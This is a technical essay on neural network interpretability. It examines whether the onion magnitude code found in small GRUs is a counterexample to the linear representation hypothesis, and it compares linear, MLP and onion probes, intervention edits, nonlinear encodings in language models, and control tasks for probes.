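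### Linear to write, nonlinear to read

The toy model writes its state linearly, as a sum of scaled embeddings. Editing the state is also linear. To change the second token from b to a, we add 0.4(a − b), whatever the other tokens are.

The difficulty is in reading the sequence back, and sequences of length two made from two tokens, a and b, are enough to show it. The weights of a and b always add up to 1.4, so the four possible states lie on a straight line, and the weight of a gives each state's position on it.

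| Sequence | Weight of a | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b, b) | 0 | b | b |
| (b, a) | 0.4 | b | a |
| (a, b) | 1 | a | b |
| (a, a) | 1.4 | a | a |

With two classes, a linear probe can cut this line at only one point. A cut at 0.7 perfectly separates the two values of the first token. But the second token alternates b, a, b, a along the line, so any single cut gets at least one of the four sequences wrong. Similarly, as we count from 0 to 99, the tens digit passes from "below 5" to "5 or more" once, but the last digit does so ten times.

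No pair of yes-or-no labels would let linear probes tell the four sequences apart, although new labels did make a linear probe work for Othello. A linear probe makes a single cut in the line for each label, and two cuts divide the line into at most three pieces.

The label "next token to output" is a closer parallel to "mine" and "yours", since it also depends on the moment. The toy model's linear classifier reads this label correctly at every step of the output phase, but only because the model subtracts a token from the state between steps. In the state at the end of the input, the next token to output is the first one, so the label doesn't help decode the others.

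Labelling each token with a numerical score makes the code linear. The score is the sum of 0.4 to the power (position − 1) over all the positions where the token occurs. For b in (b, a, b), it is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16, which equals the component of the state along b. The scores of all the tokens together determine the whole sequence. Unlike the Othello relabelling, this score contains an adjustable number, 0.4, which someone would have to work out from the hidden states. A trained GRU might have a different curve for every channel. Recovering the fifth token from the scores would also take the same peeling as before. The score therefore falls outside the limits on sensible relabelling, and by that standard the toy code is nonlinear for every position after the first.

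### Which definitions of linearity the code violates

Whether this refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Chris Olah proposed a definition of linear representation in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He thought that earlier statements of the linear representation hypothesis, including his own group's, had confused the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second claim much more important and gave it two parts. *Composition as addition* means that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means that a vector's length represents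 how strongly a feature is present, so only a change of direction can change which feature the vector represents.

The toy model satisfies addition, but it breaks the scaling rule if the features are "a in position 1", "a in position 2" and so on. For example, the model stores the sequence (b, b) as 1.4b. Adding 0.4(a − b) gives b + 0.4a, which is (b, a). Adding a vector 2.5 times as long in the same direction instead gives a + 0.4b, which is (a, b). The longer vector changes the first token to a and leaves the second as b, whereas the scaling rule predicts that it would make the second token "more a".

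In lists without repeats, position can be interpreted fairly well as an intensity, because earlier tokens are more strongly present and the order of the weights is the order of the tokens. Psychologists have long used a similar idea, the primacy gradient, to model how people recall lists in order, and Momeni and colleagues point out that the onion code is a primacy gradient. The interpretation works badly for (b, a, b), because the weight 1.16 means that b came first and also third, and no single degree of strength has that meaning.

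Olah also considered a third requirement, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but wasn't confident that it belonged in the definition. He noted that it follows from the other two when features are one-dimensional and well separated. In the onion code, nine features share each direction, so they are not well separated and the requirement has to be checked separately. The code fails it for every position after the first.

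Other definitions divide in much the same way. Two come from Garg and colleagues, and three come from a 2024 paper by Kiho Park and co-authors, which Lee and colleagues summarise. The table applies them to the second token.

| Requirement | Proposed by | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| The state is a weighted sum of feature vectors | Garg and colleagues | Met |
| A linear probe recovers each feature | Garg and colleagues | Not met |
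| Changing b to a always shifts the state within one subspace | Park and co-authors | Met, but position 1 uses the same subspace |
| A linear probe can measure the concept | Park and co-authors | Not met |
| Adding a vector changes the concept | Park and co-authors | Met, if the vector has the right length |

The toy model satisfies the definitions that concern writing or editing but fails those that concern reading. It therefore shows that adding vectors can steer a network that a linear probe can't read, although researchers often treat the two abilities as equivalent.

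Csordás and colleagues present the case as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that every feature has its own direction. It is a counterexample if "a in position 2" counts as a feature. A defender could say that the only features are the 30 tokens, each with a direction and a weight, but would then have no feature for the order of the list, which the task requires. In a comment on his own post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that a mechanism that is hard to express in linear directions counts as evidence against the hypothesis, and that people often defend the hypothesis by making the word "feature" vaguer. The case does not contradict the weak form of the hypothesis.

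Lee and colleagues recommend narrower claims of linearity, each naming a model, a place in it, a feature and a set of inputs. The magnitude code contradicts such a claim about the token in second position in the final state of a small GRU trained with feedback, but the claim is true for the same token in a GRU with 1,024 channels.

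## Which decoders can read the magnitude code

The evidence that small GRUs store a list by magnitude comes from editing the hidden state and from training probes to read it. Csordás and colleagues first tested two linear hypotheses and turned to the onion code only after both had failed on networks with 48 and 64 channels. Every test used the hidden state right after the last input token.

### One subspace per position

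Their first hypothesis was that each position in the list has its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state that no other position uses. If so, copying the contents of one subspace from another hidden state should change one output token and leave the others unchanged.

Each test case starts with a target list that the edited network should output, such as (b, d, a, c), and a random selection of about half its positions, such as 1 and 3. The *base* list is the target with random tokens at the selected positions, such as (x, d, y, c). The *source* list is the target with random tokens at the other positions, such as (b, e, a, f). The network reads both lists separately. The experimenters then copy the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source state into the base state and let the network continue. The edit succeeds only if the output is exactly (b, d, a, c).

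Nobody knows in advance which directions to copy, so the method has to learn them. It trains a rotation matrix R, which re-expresses the state in new coordinates, and an assignment, which gives each new coordinate to one position or to none. (The unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the length of the list.) Let m be a vector with a 1 for every coordinate that belongs to a selected position and a 0 for every other. The edited state is then

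h′ = Rᵀ(m ⊙ R h_source + (1 − m) ⊙ R h_base),

where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The GRU's own weights stay frozen. Training changes only the rotation and the assignment, to make the network output the intended lists as often as possible.

### Subspaces for pairs

The edits worked on networks with 512 or more channels but not on smaller ones. Csordás and colleagues next supposed that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input. After outputting d, it could find the stored pair that begins with d and output the second token. This is enough for any list without repeats, but (d, a, d, c) contains two pairs that begin with d, so the network would also need another mechanism.

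Most tokens belong to two pairs, so changing one token means copying two subspaces from a source list that has the same neighbours around that token as the base list. Csordás and colleagues changed only one token per test, because copying many pairs at once would replace most of the state and make the test too easy. Any network with a separate subspace for each position should also pass this test, since the pair edit copies everything the position edit copies, and more.

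### Adding a scaled difference

Pairs accounted for the network with 256 channels and partly for the one with 128, but not for the two smallest. The third hypothesis was the onion code. Its test copies nothing from another state. Instead, it learns a vector E[x] for each of the 30 tokens, separate from the GRU's own embeddings, and a scale for each position j:

s_j = g ⊙ γʲ + βj + b.

Here g, γ, β and b each contain one learned number per channel. The exponential term does most of the work, and the other two allow a steady drift and a constant. To replace one token at position j with another, the edit is

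h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]).

The table gives the share of successful edits for each network size, averaged over five training runs.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying position subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Copying pair subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding a scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

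The fairest comparison is between the pair and onion edits in the last two rows, since both change one token at a time. The position edit changes about half the list, all of which must be correct. Yet at 64 channels, the pair edit reaches only 1%, hardly better than the position edit, while the onion edit reaches 87%.

The onion edit's result does not come from having more parameters. With 64 channels, it learns 30 × 64 numbers for the token vectors and 4 × 64 for the scales, or 2,176 in total. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 2,016 degrees of freedom, and the linear methods learn the assignment in addition to the rotation.

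As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1 and got 21%. The formula then becomes g + b + j, which changes linearly with position. The learned token vectors can absorb the slope, so the control allows any linear change of scale but no exponential one. Much of the 21% could come from the first position alone. If the edits fall evenly on all positions of the test lists, about one in six concerns the first token, so a single scale that suited only that position would already score about 16%.

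The onion edit is in one respect a weaker test than the subspace edits, because it inserts vectors trained to produce the right output rather than what the network produced for another list. Csordás and colleagues prove that the edit is equivalent to swapping "onion features" between two states, but they define those features by the same learned vectors, so the proof does not mean that the test uses the network's own source state. The edit is still constrained, because the same 30 vectors and scale formula have to work for every list.

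### Five probes on the same state

Csordás and colleagues also trained five probes to recover the list from the final state of the 64-channel networks. The linear probe and the MLP probe each produce all their answers in one pass, as 30 scores for each of the nine positions. Two other probes are GRUs that start from the state and output one token per step. Only one of these GRUs receives its previous output as input, as the original network does, and it checks that the decoding is easy to learn.

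They designed the fifth, the onion probe, for this code. It repeats three steps for each position:

1. *Classify.* A small MLP scores the 30 tokens from the current state, and the highest score gives the output.
2. *Scale.* The probe computes the scale for this position, with a formula of the same form as in the onion edit.
3. *Subtract.* The probe multiplies the learned vector of the chosen token by that scale, subtracts the result from the state, and returns to the first step.

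The MLP normalises its input before classifying. Csordás and colleagues found that this step is not necessary but greatly helps training, probably because each subtraction shrinks what remains of the state and normalising brings it back to a constant size.

The table shows the accuracy of each probe, with a conversion to accuracy per token that the next paragraphs explain.

| Probe | Accuracy | Equivalent accuracy per token |
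|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 43% |
| MLP | 4% | 57% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 80% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 99.7% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 99.5% |

The published figures are almost certainly the percentage of lists decoded with every token correct. A random guess among 30 tokens is right 3.3% of the time, so if the figures were per token, the linear probe would do worse than guessing. The 98% for the GRU with feedback is also close to the 97% of lists that the original network repeats exactly.

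Scoring whole lists makes the gap between the probes look much larger than scoring individual tokens would. If a probe gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a list of length L right with probability p to the power L. The test set has almost no lists of one to three tokens, because it excludes training lists, and the million training lists contain nearly all of the 27,930 possible lists that short. The estimate of per-token accuracy from whole-list accuracy therefore assumes that lengths four to nine are equally common. Under these assumptions, the MLP probe gets somewhat more than half of the tokens right, and the onion probe gets nearly all of them right.

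Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the first tokens in an onion code should be the easiest to read. A probe that always read the first three tokens correctly and guessed the rest would get about half of all tokens right but fewer than 1% of whole lists. So the linear probe may have found something even though it scored only 1%. That score fits well with the toy model, in which a linear probe can read the first position but none of the later ones.

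### Expressiveness is not a single scale

For the 64-channel GRUs, replacing a linear probe with an MLP raises the score only from 1% to 4%. A researcher who ranks probes from weak to strong, with linear probes at the bottom, MLP probes above them and an unlimited decoder at the top, would try an MLP if they worried that a linear probe was missing something. After seeing the 4% score, they would probably conclude, wrongly, that the state does not contain the list.

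The onion probe's classifier is itself a small MLP, so the difference between it and the MLP probe lies in how the classifier is applied. The onion probe classifies once per position and removes each answer from the state before looking for the next, while the MLP probe predicts all nine positions at once.

For lists of nine tokens made only from a and b, the 512 possible states lie along a line, as the four states for lists of length two did. The ninth token switches between a and b from each state to the next, so it switches 511 times. An MLP with one hidden layer of n units, each computing max(0, z), maps a position on the line to a score whose graph has at most n + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the decision threshold at most once, so the MLP needs at least 510 hidden units to read the ninth token. It must also place the crossings precisely, because some neighbouring states are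 only 0.04% of the line's length apart. The onion loop needs nine comparisons and at most nine subtractions.

The toy model's own decoder puts a *linear* classifier inside such a loop and reads these lists perfectly. But when the target has a single label, the loop runs only once and makes one linear cut, so the decoder cannot compute the XOR of two bits. An MLP with two hidden units can compute the XOR but cannot read the ninth token, so neither decoder can do everything the other can.

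The loop also has to subtract the right amount at each step. Matching pursuit, a standard signal-processing algorithm, likewise finds the strongest component, subtracts it and repeats, but it subtracts everything it finds along that component. The toy model's state for (b, a, b) is 1.16b + 0.4a. Matching pursuit would remove all of the 1.16b, including the third token's contribution. The onion probe avoids this because its scale depends on the position.

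A GRU probe that receives its previous output recovers 98% of the lists, while an otherwise identical probe without this feedback recovers 25%. The GRU without feedback could in principle subtract the right token by itself, since it is recurrent and its state determines its output, but it would have to identify that token within a single smooth update. With feedback, picking the highest score selects one token even when the state is ambiguous, and the GRU receives that token's exact embedding to subtract.

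Csordás and colleagues write that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion code, which goes further than their results. The toy model has finitely many distinct states, so a wide enough MLP could read it perfectly. The linear probe's failure is reliable evidence of a limit on linear decoders, because standard training of a linear classifier cannot get stuck in a false optimum. The MLP's 4% result shows only what one MLP learned from the available data.

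Theory also suggests that adding a little nonlinearity to a decoder helps little if it is in the wrong place. Garg and colleagues use a classical result in which the nonlinear decoder is basis pursuit. Among all combinations of features that would produce the observed state, basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest total weight. By contrast, Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. Such a probe is nonlinear, but it still compares one weighted sum with a threshold.

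### Checking the methods on linear codes

Both the linear probe and the MLP probe work on 64-channel networks when the code is linear. On GRUs of that size trained without feedback, which can't use an onion code, the linear probe recovered 89% of the lists and the MLP probe 95%. Network size alone therefore doesn't explain why the linear methods failed at 64 channels.

The same networks can show whether the onion methods respond *only* to onion codes. The next table compares these networks with two kinds of GRU trained with feedback: the small ones in question and the largest ones, which have a separate subspace for each position.

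| Method | 64 channels, feedback | 64 channels, no feedback | 1,024 channels, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| MLP probe | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Copying position subspaces | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Copying pair subspaces | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| Adding a scaled difference | 87% | 41% | 94% |

The onion probe does almost equally well on all three kinds of network, so its success doesn't show which code a network uses. A researcher who had tried only this probe would have wrongly concluded that all three use an onion code. The probe works even when each position has its own subspace, because it can still find the first token, subtract it, and use its MLP to find the first of those that remain.

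The onion edit also works on the largest networks. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the gates, which also close as the list goes on in these networks, but abruptly. The scale formula can't fit an abrupt change, but it has separate parameters for every channel, and a combination of many gradual curves across 1,024 channels comes close enough. A method that fits a separate curve to each channel can therefore approximate a code that stores each position in different channels.

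The case for the onion code in the 64-channel networks therefore depends on two contrasts. The linear probe and the pair edit fail on the networks trained with feedback but work on those of the same size trained without it. The failure is therefore unlikely to be due to the methods, and it shows that the list has no comparable linear form in the networks with feedback. The onion edit shows the opposite pattern, falling from 87% with feedback to 41% without it, so at this size it is not flexible enough to succeed on every code.

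The second contrast is weaker because the onion edit still succeeds 41% of the time on a linear code, and the contrast shrinks as the networks grow. Without feedback, the edit's success rate reaches 76% at 128 channels and 98% at 1,024, even though copying position subspaces works on practically every test at these sizes, so the edit could not have identified an onion code in a large network.

The table also shows that a linear probe can read a token that the position edit cannot change by itself. On the 64-channel networks without feedback, the probe recovers 89% of the lists, but the position edit succeeds only 37% of the time. The 256-channel networks with feedback show the same pattern, at 89% and 18%. Pair subspaces would explain both cases. If the state stores a token in two pairs, a probe can read it from either, but an edit that changes only one leaves two conflicting copies.

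### Onion or some other nonlinear code?

These contrasts separate linear codes from codes that linear methods cannot read, but not the onion code from similar nonlinear ones. Momeni and colleagues had this problem with their LSTM that repeats English words. They compared subspace edits, the onion edit and an edit for a spiral code, in which a token's vector also rotates with position. Each edit replaced one phoneme, and the whole output had to match. The edits turned real words into invented ones, invented words into real ones, or one real word into another.

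| Edit | Real to invented | Invented to real | Real to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying position subspaces | 0% | 10% | 57% |
| Copying pair subspaces | 17% | 23% | 70% |
| Onion | 63% | 90% | 99.4% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% | 99.6% |

On edits between real words, the onion and spiral codes perform almost equally well, and even the subspace edits succeed more than half the time. The network was trained only on real words, so its decoder probably turns many imperfect edits into the intended word. A clear difference appears only on the harder edits, whose result is an invented word. On these, the onion edit does worse mainly from the fourth position onwards, where a shrinking scale alone leaves the positions too close together.

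The spiral edit has fewer parameters than the onion edit, so extra parameters do not explain its advantage. Adding the spiral edit's rotation to the onion formula lowered its success from 65% to 62%. The rotation helped only with a scale that shrinks steadily, raising success from 64% to 72%.

The shape of the scale is harder to establish. Momeni and colleagues tried the harder edits without the exponential term in the onion formula, so the scale changed linearly. These edits succeeded 66% of the time, against 65% with the full formula. Edits with a freely chosen scale for each position succeeded 77% of the time, so neither formula was close to the best that such an edit can do. In the GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, restricting the scale to a linear one cut success from 87% to 21%. The evidence for an exponential scale therefore comes from the GRUs and not from the LSTM.

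## Evidence for nonlinear encodings in larger models

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only small gated networks on one simple task, and that the larger of these networks used linear codes instead of the onion code. But they argue that language models face pressure to compress too, so similar codes might appear in them.

That is a good reason to look for nonlinear encodings, but it doesn't show how often linear probes miss something in the models people use. To find out, we need variables that a pretrained model demonstrably uses but no linear probe can read.

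### The search so far

As of August 2025, there was no known example of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable through a nonlinear representation, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). A causal variable here is a quantity in an algorithm that the network carries out, such as "the first two objects are the same", where changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the onion paper, so he had good reason to mention a counterexample if he knew of one.

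The statement is weaker evidence for linearity than it first appears. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and more, and note that all of them assume a linear transformation will reveal the relevant variable if it is present. Such studies could find only linear variables, the problem Smith had pointed out. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists nearly 40 papers that assume linearity to justify a method and only six that report counterexamples.

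Apart from the onion paper, most of those counterexamples concern pretrained language models:

| Reported shape | What it represents | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Spiral | The periodic table | Llama 3 70B |

The survey also lists a less familiar format for the token "an" in GPT-2 Large. It was published in September 2026, a year after Geiger and colleagues wrote, but its entries do not necessarily overturn their statement. Geiger and colleagues knew about the circles and classed them as linear. The survey's table sorts cases by shape and does not record whether the network uses what it represents. The survey also covers only papers that discuss the linear representation hypothesis by name, so it could have missed a case.

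### Circles and spirals

The circles come from a 2025 paper by Joshua Engels and co-authors. Suppose a network spaces the seven days evenly around a circle, so that day d, counting from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, has the coordinates

(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7).

No single direction puts the days in order. Along the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate because each is one step from Monday, as do Wednesday and Saturday (two steps) and Thursday and Friday (three steps). If "linear" means one direction per concept, as in the strong form of the hypothesis, the circle is a counterexample.

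A linear probe can still read the day from the circle perfectly, though, because the probe computes a separate weighted sum for each class. If the class for day j has weights (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7), its score on day d is cos(2π(d − j)/7), which is largest when j = d. Since a fixed linear readout recovers the day, the circle is not a genuinely nonlinear encoding, whether or not the network uses it.

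Some other questions about the same circle can't be answered with a linear readout. A weighted sum fitted to the number d explains only 66% of its variance, since Sunday (6) sits next to Monday (0). A single straight line can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. Here a sensible relabelling is easy to find, because we can use the probe to decode the day and then look up the answer.

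Lee and colleagues count the circle as nonlinear, while Geiger and colleagues call it multi-dimensional but linear. Both would expect the same probe results. By the stricter definition that Lee and colleagues propose at the end of their survey, the day of the week on this circle is linear, because that definition allows any matrix of weights and takes the highest-scoring class as the prediction when there are many classes.

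A linear probe can identify a value from any arrangement of points, not only a circle, if each value has its own point in the hidden state and its own class in the probe. The probe gives class j the score 2p_j · h − |p_j|², where p_j is the point for that class, so the class whose point is nearest to h scores highest. Numbers on a spiral can be read in the same way, as long as noise doesn't blur neighbouring points together. Linear probes can fail when one label covers many states that lie far apart with other labels in between, as with the second token of an onion code or the colour of an Othello disc.

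A circle in the hidden states may not mean that the network computes with it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a circle of months without using a language model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, then applied principal component analysis, a linear method for finding the directions of greatest variation, to the columns for the twelve months. The months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. A language model could learn that shape from word statistics alone, so showing that it uses the circle requires an intervention.

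### More features than neurons

A layer can also be hard to read linearly even when it stores features along ordinary directions. If it has more features than neurons, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so a readout for one feature picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

This overlap explains the k² in Garg and colleagues' result on linear readouts, where k is the number of features active at once. If any two directions overlap by at most μ, the active features can distort a linear reading by up to about kμ, so the overlap has to stay below ε/k to keep the error below ε. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so d has to grow as k². More precisely, Garg and colleagues proved that for m possible features, k² log m neurons are enough and (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary, up to constant factors that depend on ε. The classical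 figure for a nonlinear decoder was k log(m/k).

The three expressions have the following values for m = 100 million possible features and an error tolerance of 0.25, with natural logarithms and without the constants.

| Features active at once | Enough with a nonlinear decoder | Necessary with a linear one | Enough with a linear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 161 | 700 | 1,842 |
| 100 | 1,382 | 30,000 | 184,207 |

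These figures omit the constants, so they are not actual neuron counts, and only the growth from one row to the next is meaningful. With ten times as many active features, a nonlinear decoder needs about 9 times as many neurons, while a linear one needs between 43 and 100 times as many. The total number of features hardly matters for either decoder, because it appears only inside a logarithm. A layer can therefore make a very large number of features linearly readable, as long as few are active at once.

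Of the three conditions, use is the hardest for this kind of storage to meet. In a layer too narrow for linear access, no set of linear readouts recovers all the features accurately, and relabelling them one by one would not obviously help. But a single neuron in the next layer has nearly the same limit as a linear probe, and basis pursuit requires solving an optimisation problem for every hidden state. A network could perhaps approximate basis pursuit over several layers, as the small GRUs decode an onion code over several steps. However, these theorems show only what is possible, and give no evidence that a pretrained language model stores or decodes features this way.

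The same analysis also complicates the idea that each feature has one direction. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the vector that writes a feature is nearly perpendicular to the vector that reads it, yet every feature can still be read linearly. The readouts work because each reading vector barely overlaps with the *other* features' writing vectors. A researcher who finds an accurate linear probe therefore can't assume that adding its weights to the hidden state is the right way to edit the feature.

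The bounds assume nothing about which features occur together, while real features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues studied how this changes what a network learns. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was

ReLU(WᵀW f + b),

where f is the list of features, W the learned directions and ReLU the function max(0, z). They distinguish *linear superposition*, where a weighted sum can recover a feature's value almost completely, from *nonlinear superposition*, where only some other decoder can.

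In a test with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, the kind of superposition depended on the width of the narrow layer. With fewer than six neurons, the autoencoder placed the features on a circle and relied on their correlations. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to suppress the unwanted readings. With twelve, each feature had its own direction. On the Wikipedia data, linear superposition was more prominent when the layer was very narrow or when training used weight decay, which penalises large weights. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so there is some reason to expect linear superposition in them too, but these autoencoders only reproduce their input, while language models have to predict text.

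A standard linear probe would detect even the features in opposite pairs. Suppose two rare features share one axis and never occur together, with the first adding 1 and the second subtracting 1. The best weighted sum explains only about half the variance of the first feature, because the second pushes the estimate below zero. The pair is therefore nonlinear by the definition of Prieto and colleagues. But a threshold at ½ always shows correctly whether the first feature is present. A probe for presence or absence has such a threshold, so this format also fails to meet the condition that no fixed linear readout works.

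### Directions that change with context

A probe can also fail because of where its training data came from. In January 2026, Andrew Lampinen and co-authors reported that directions in language models can change meaning during a conversation. A linear probe may therefore read a concept well at one point and fail later, even though the concept is encoded linearly at each point taken separately.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide a way to calculate how much a probe loses. They consider a concept, say square or circle, in two contexts, say red and blue. In each context, the concept's direction runs from the average hidden state for circles to the average for squares. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, α, is 1 when they are parallel, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For a probe trained on red shapes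 and tested on blue ones, the error is approximately

Φ(−α · |u| / 2σ),

where |u| is the distance between the blue averages, σ is the spread of the blue states along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They assume that the threshold moves to the midpoint of the new context.

The two directions can be split into a part that both contexts share and a part that changes sign between them. The second part depends on shape and colour jointly, as an XOR does. In Yang and colleagues' model, the two parts are perpendicular, so a probe trained on both contexts can use the shared part alone. If the noise is the same in every direction, the probe's error is Φ(−√((1 + α)/2) · |u| / 2σ). The table assumes |u| / 2σ = 2.

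| α | Error of a probe from the other context | Error of a probe along the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 4% |
| 0 | 50% | 8% |
| −1 | 98% | 50% |

At α = 0, a probe trained in one context is useless in the other, yet a single set of weights would be right 92% of the time in both. A fixed probe's failure in a new context is therefore poor evidence that no fixed probe would work. Researchers should retrain the probe on a mixture of contexts before trying a nonlinear one.

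Every fixed linear probe fails only when α is near −1, as happened with Othello, where the colour probes for black's moves and white's moves were nearly negations of each other. Here again, relabelling might make the code linear. Suppose a conversation sets up a fiction and the direction for "true" begins to track what is true in the story. The label "true in this story" might make the code linear throughout, and it would be a sensible label because someone could apply it without looking at the hidden states. If no such label worked, and if edits showed that the network used the direction, a change of meaning within a conversation would meet all three conditions, but a probe's failure alone doesn't establish any of them.

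Partial alignment seems to be common in practice. Yang and colleagues show that α levels off well below 1 during training in an image network. They also prove that, in their model, a nonlinear activation function makes the directions less parallel than they were just before it, and they report evidence of the same effect in the language model Gemma 4. Removing the nonlinearity helped linear probes generalize to new contexts. Part of the apparent limit of linear probes may therefore come from where in the network they are applied.

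### A stronger probe that found nothing

In Jiang (2026), *Refit the Probe*, MLP probes mostly did not beat linear probes. They should have done so often if linear probes were missing a great deal. Jiang trained small four-layer transformers and four-layer Mamba models on sequences with two types of bracket. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that carries a running state. One group of networks learned to predict the type of bracket at the top of the stack (the list of brackets still open) just after a closing bracket. Another group learned to predict only the size of the stack, either exactly or as one of two classes.

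Jiang then probed both groups for the exposed bracket's type. The test positions were matched so that neither the counts of each bracket nor the last four tokens gave any clue, which put chance at exactly 50%. These are the results from the third layer for the networks where Jiang gives both probes' scores:

| Network learned to predict | Architecture | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
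| Bracket type | Transformer | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Bracket type | Mamba | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| Stack size, two classes | Transformer | 56.0% | 52.5% |

In the network trained on stack size, the MLP recovered nothing that the linear probe had missed, and did slightly worse. The network probably did not keep the bracket type in any easily decoded form, because the task does not require it. Counting is enough to find the size of a stack, so "([" and "[(" have the same answer.

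Since both probes were near chance, the result does not show that the bracket type had a linear code. The information could still have been present, since an MLP probe recovered only 4% of the lists from the 64-channel GRUs, which did store them. But the network's correct answers never depend on the bracket type, so there is little reason to suspect a hidden code for it, and an unused trace of the type would fail the condition that the network uses the variable.

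Jiang also compared the two probes on variables that the networks did have to track, such as the stack size. At the layers where these became readable, the MLP probe was never more than 0.75 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe. At Mamba's first layer the gap was about 6 points, but one layer later the linear probe was 99.9% accurate. Either the first layer held the stack size in a partly nonlinear form, or the MLP probe computed a step that the network performs in its second layer. In both cases, linear probes alone would have revealed the variable one layer later than the MLP probe did.

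### Linear probes as a default

The best argument for starting with linear probes is that a network benefits from making its variables linearly readable. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read such a variable in one step, while other formats take more computation to decode. A linear probe can also read most of the supposed exceptions in language models once it has a class for every value, a threshold, or training data from more than one context.

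Some of Jiang's results suggest that networks depend heavily on information that linear probes can decode. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Removing up to 256 directions that linear probes had found, out of 768 dimensions, reduced accuracy above chance by an average of 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba. Removing as many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The results varied a lot between training runs, but a model with a complete nonlinear backup of this information would have lost far less accuracy.

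One of the smaller networks, the four-layer Mamba, behaved differently in a single training run. Removing 23 directions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, practically chance, but the network still solved the task as before. A nonlinear copy of the variable could explain this. Jiang does not claim to have found one and notes that results varied so widely between runs that this one may not be exceptional.

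The main reason to doubt the default is that researchers have searched so little for nonlinear codes. A few papers give counterexamples, but we can't estimate from them how common such codes are. Linear methods also fail to extract some facts that language models have learned. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a linear map could take the hidden state for a country to the one for its capital, but no linear map worked well from a company to its chief executive, although the models had learned both relations well. Later layers may look up the executive's name, in which case the earlier state never contained it, or the earlier state may encode the name nonlinearly. A linear probe can't distinguish between these explanations.

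This evidence suggests that linear probes have missed little when the target is a single concept with a modest number of values, such as a sentiment or a day of the week. The onion code appeared with a different kind of target, the order of items that can repeat, and a language model faces the same problem whenever it has to copy a list. Results on single concepts are weak evidence about such targets, so a linear probe's failure on one of them is a reason to try a stronger decoder.

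## Testing whether the probe did the work

A researcher who uses a stronger decoder needs to know how much of the answer the decoder itself computed. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in a hidden state from one that a probe can merely compute from that state. They recommend several baselines for telling the two apart: random labels, untrained networks, and a measure of how complex the probe had to be.

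### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, while probing ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech. In the real task, the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as adjective or plural noun. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how often each tag appears in the real data, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

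Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table gives both accuracies in percent and selectivity in percentage points, for a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no rank limit | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
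| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, and it can memorise nearly all the random ones, so its small advantage may come from its capacity. A rank limit of 10 makes a probe compress the hidden state into ten numbers before it scores the tags. This barely reduces accuracy on the real task but lowers the MLP's control accuracy by 12 points. Smaller training sets and weight decay could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably do so.

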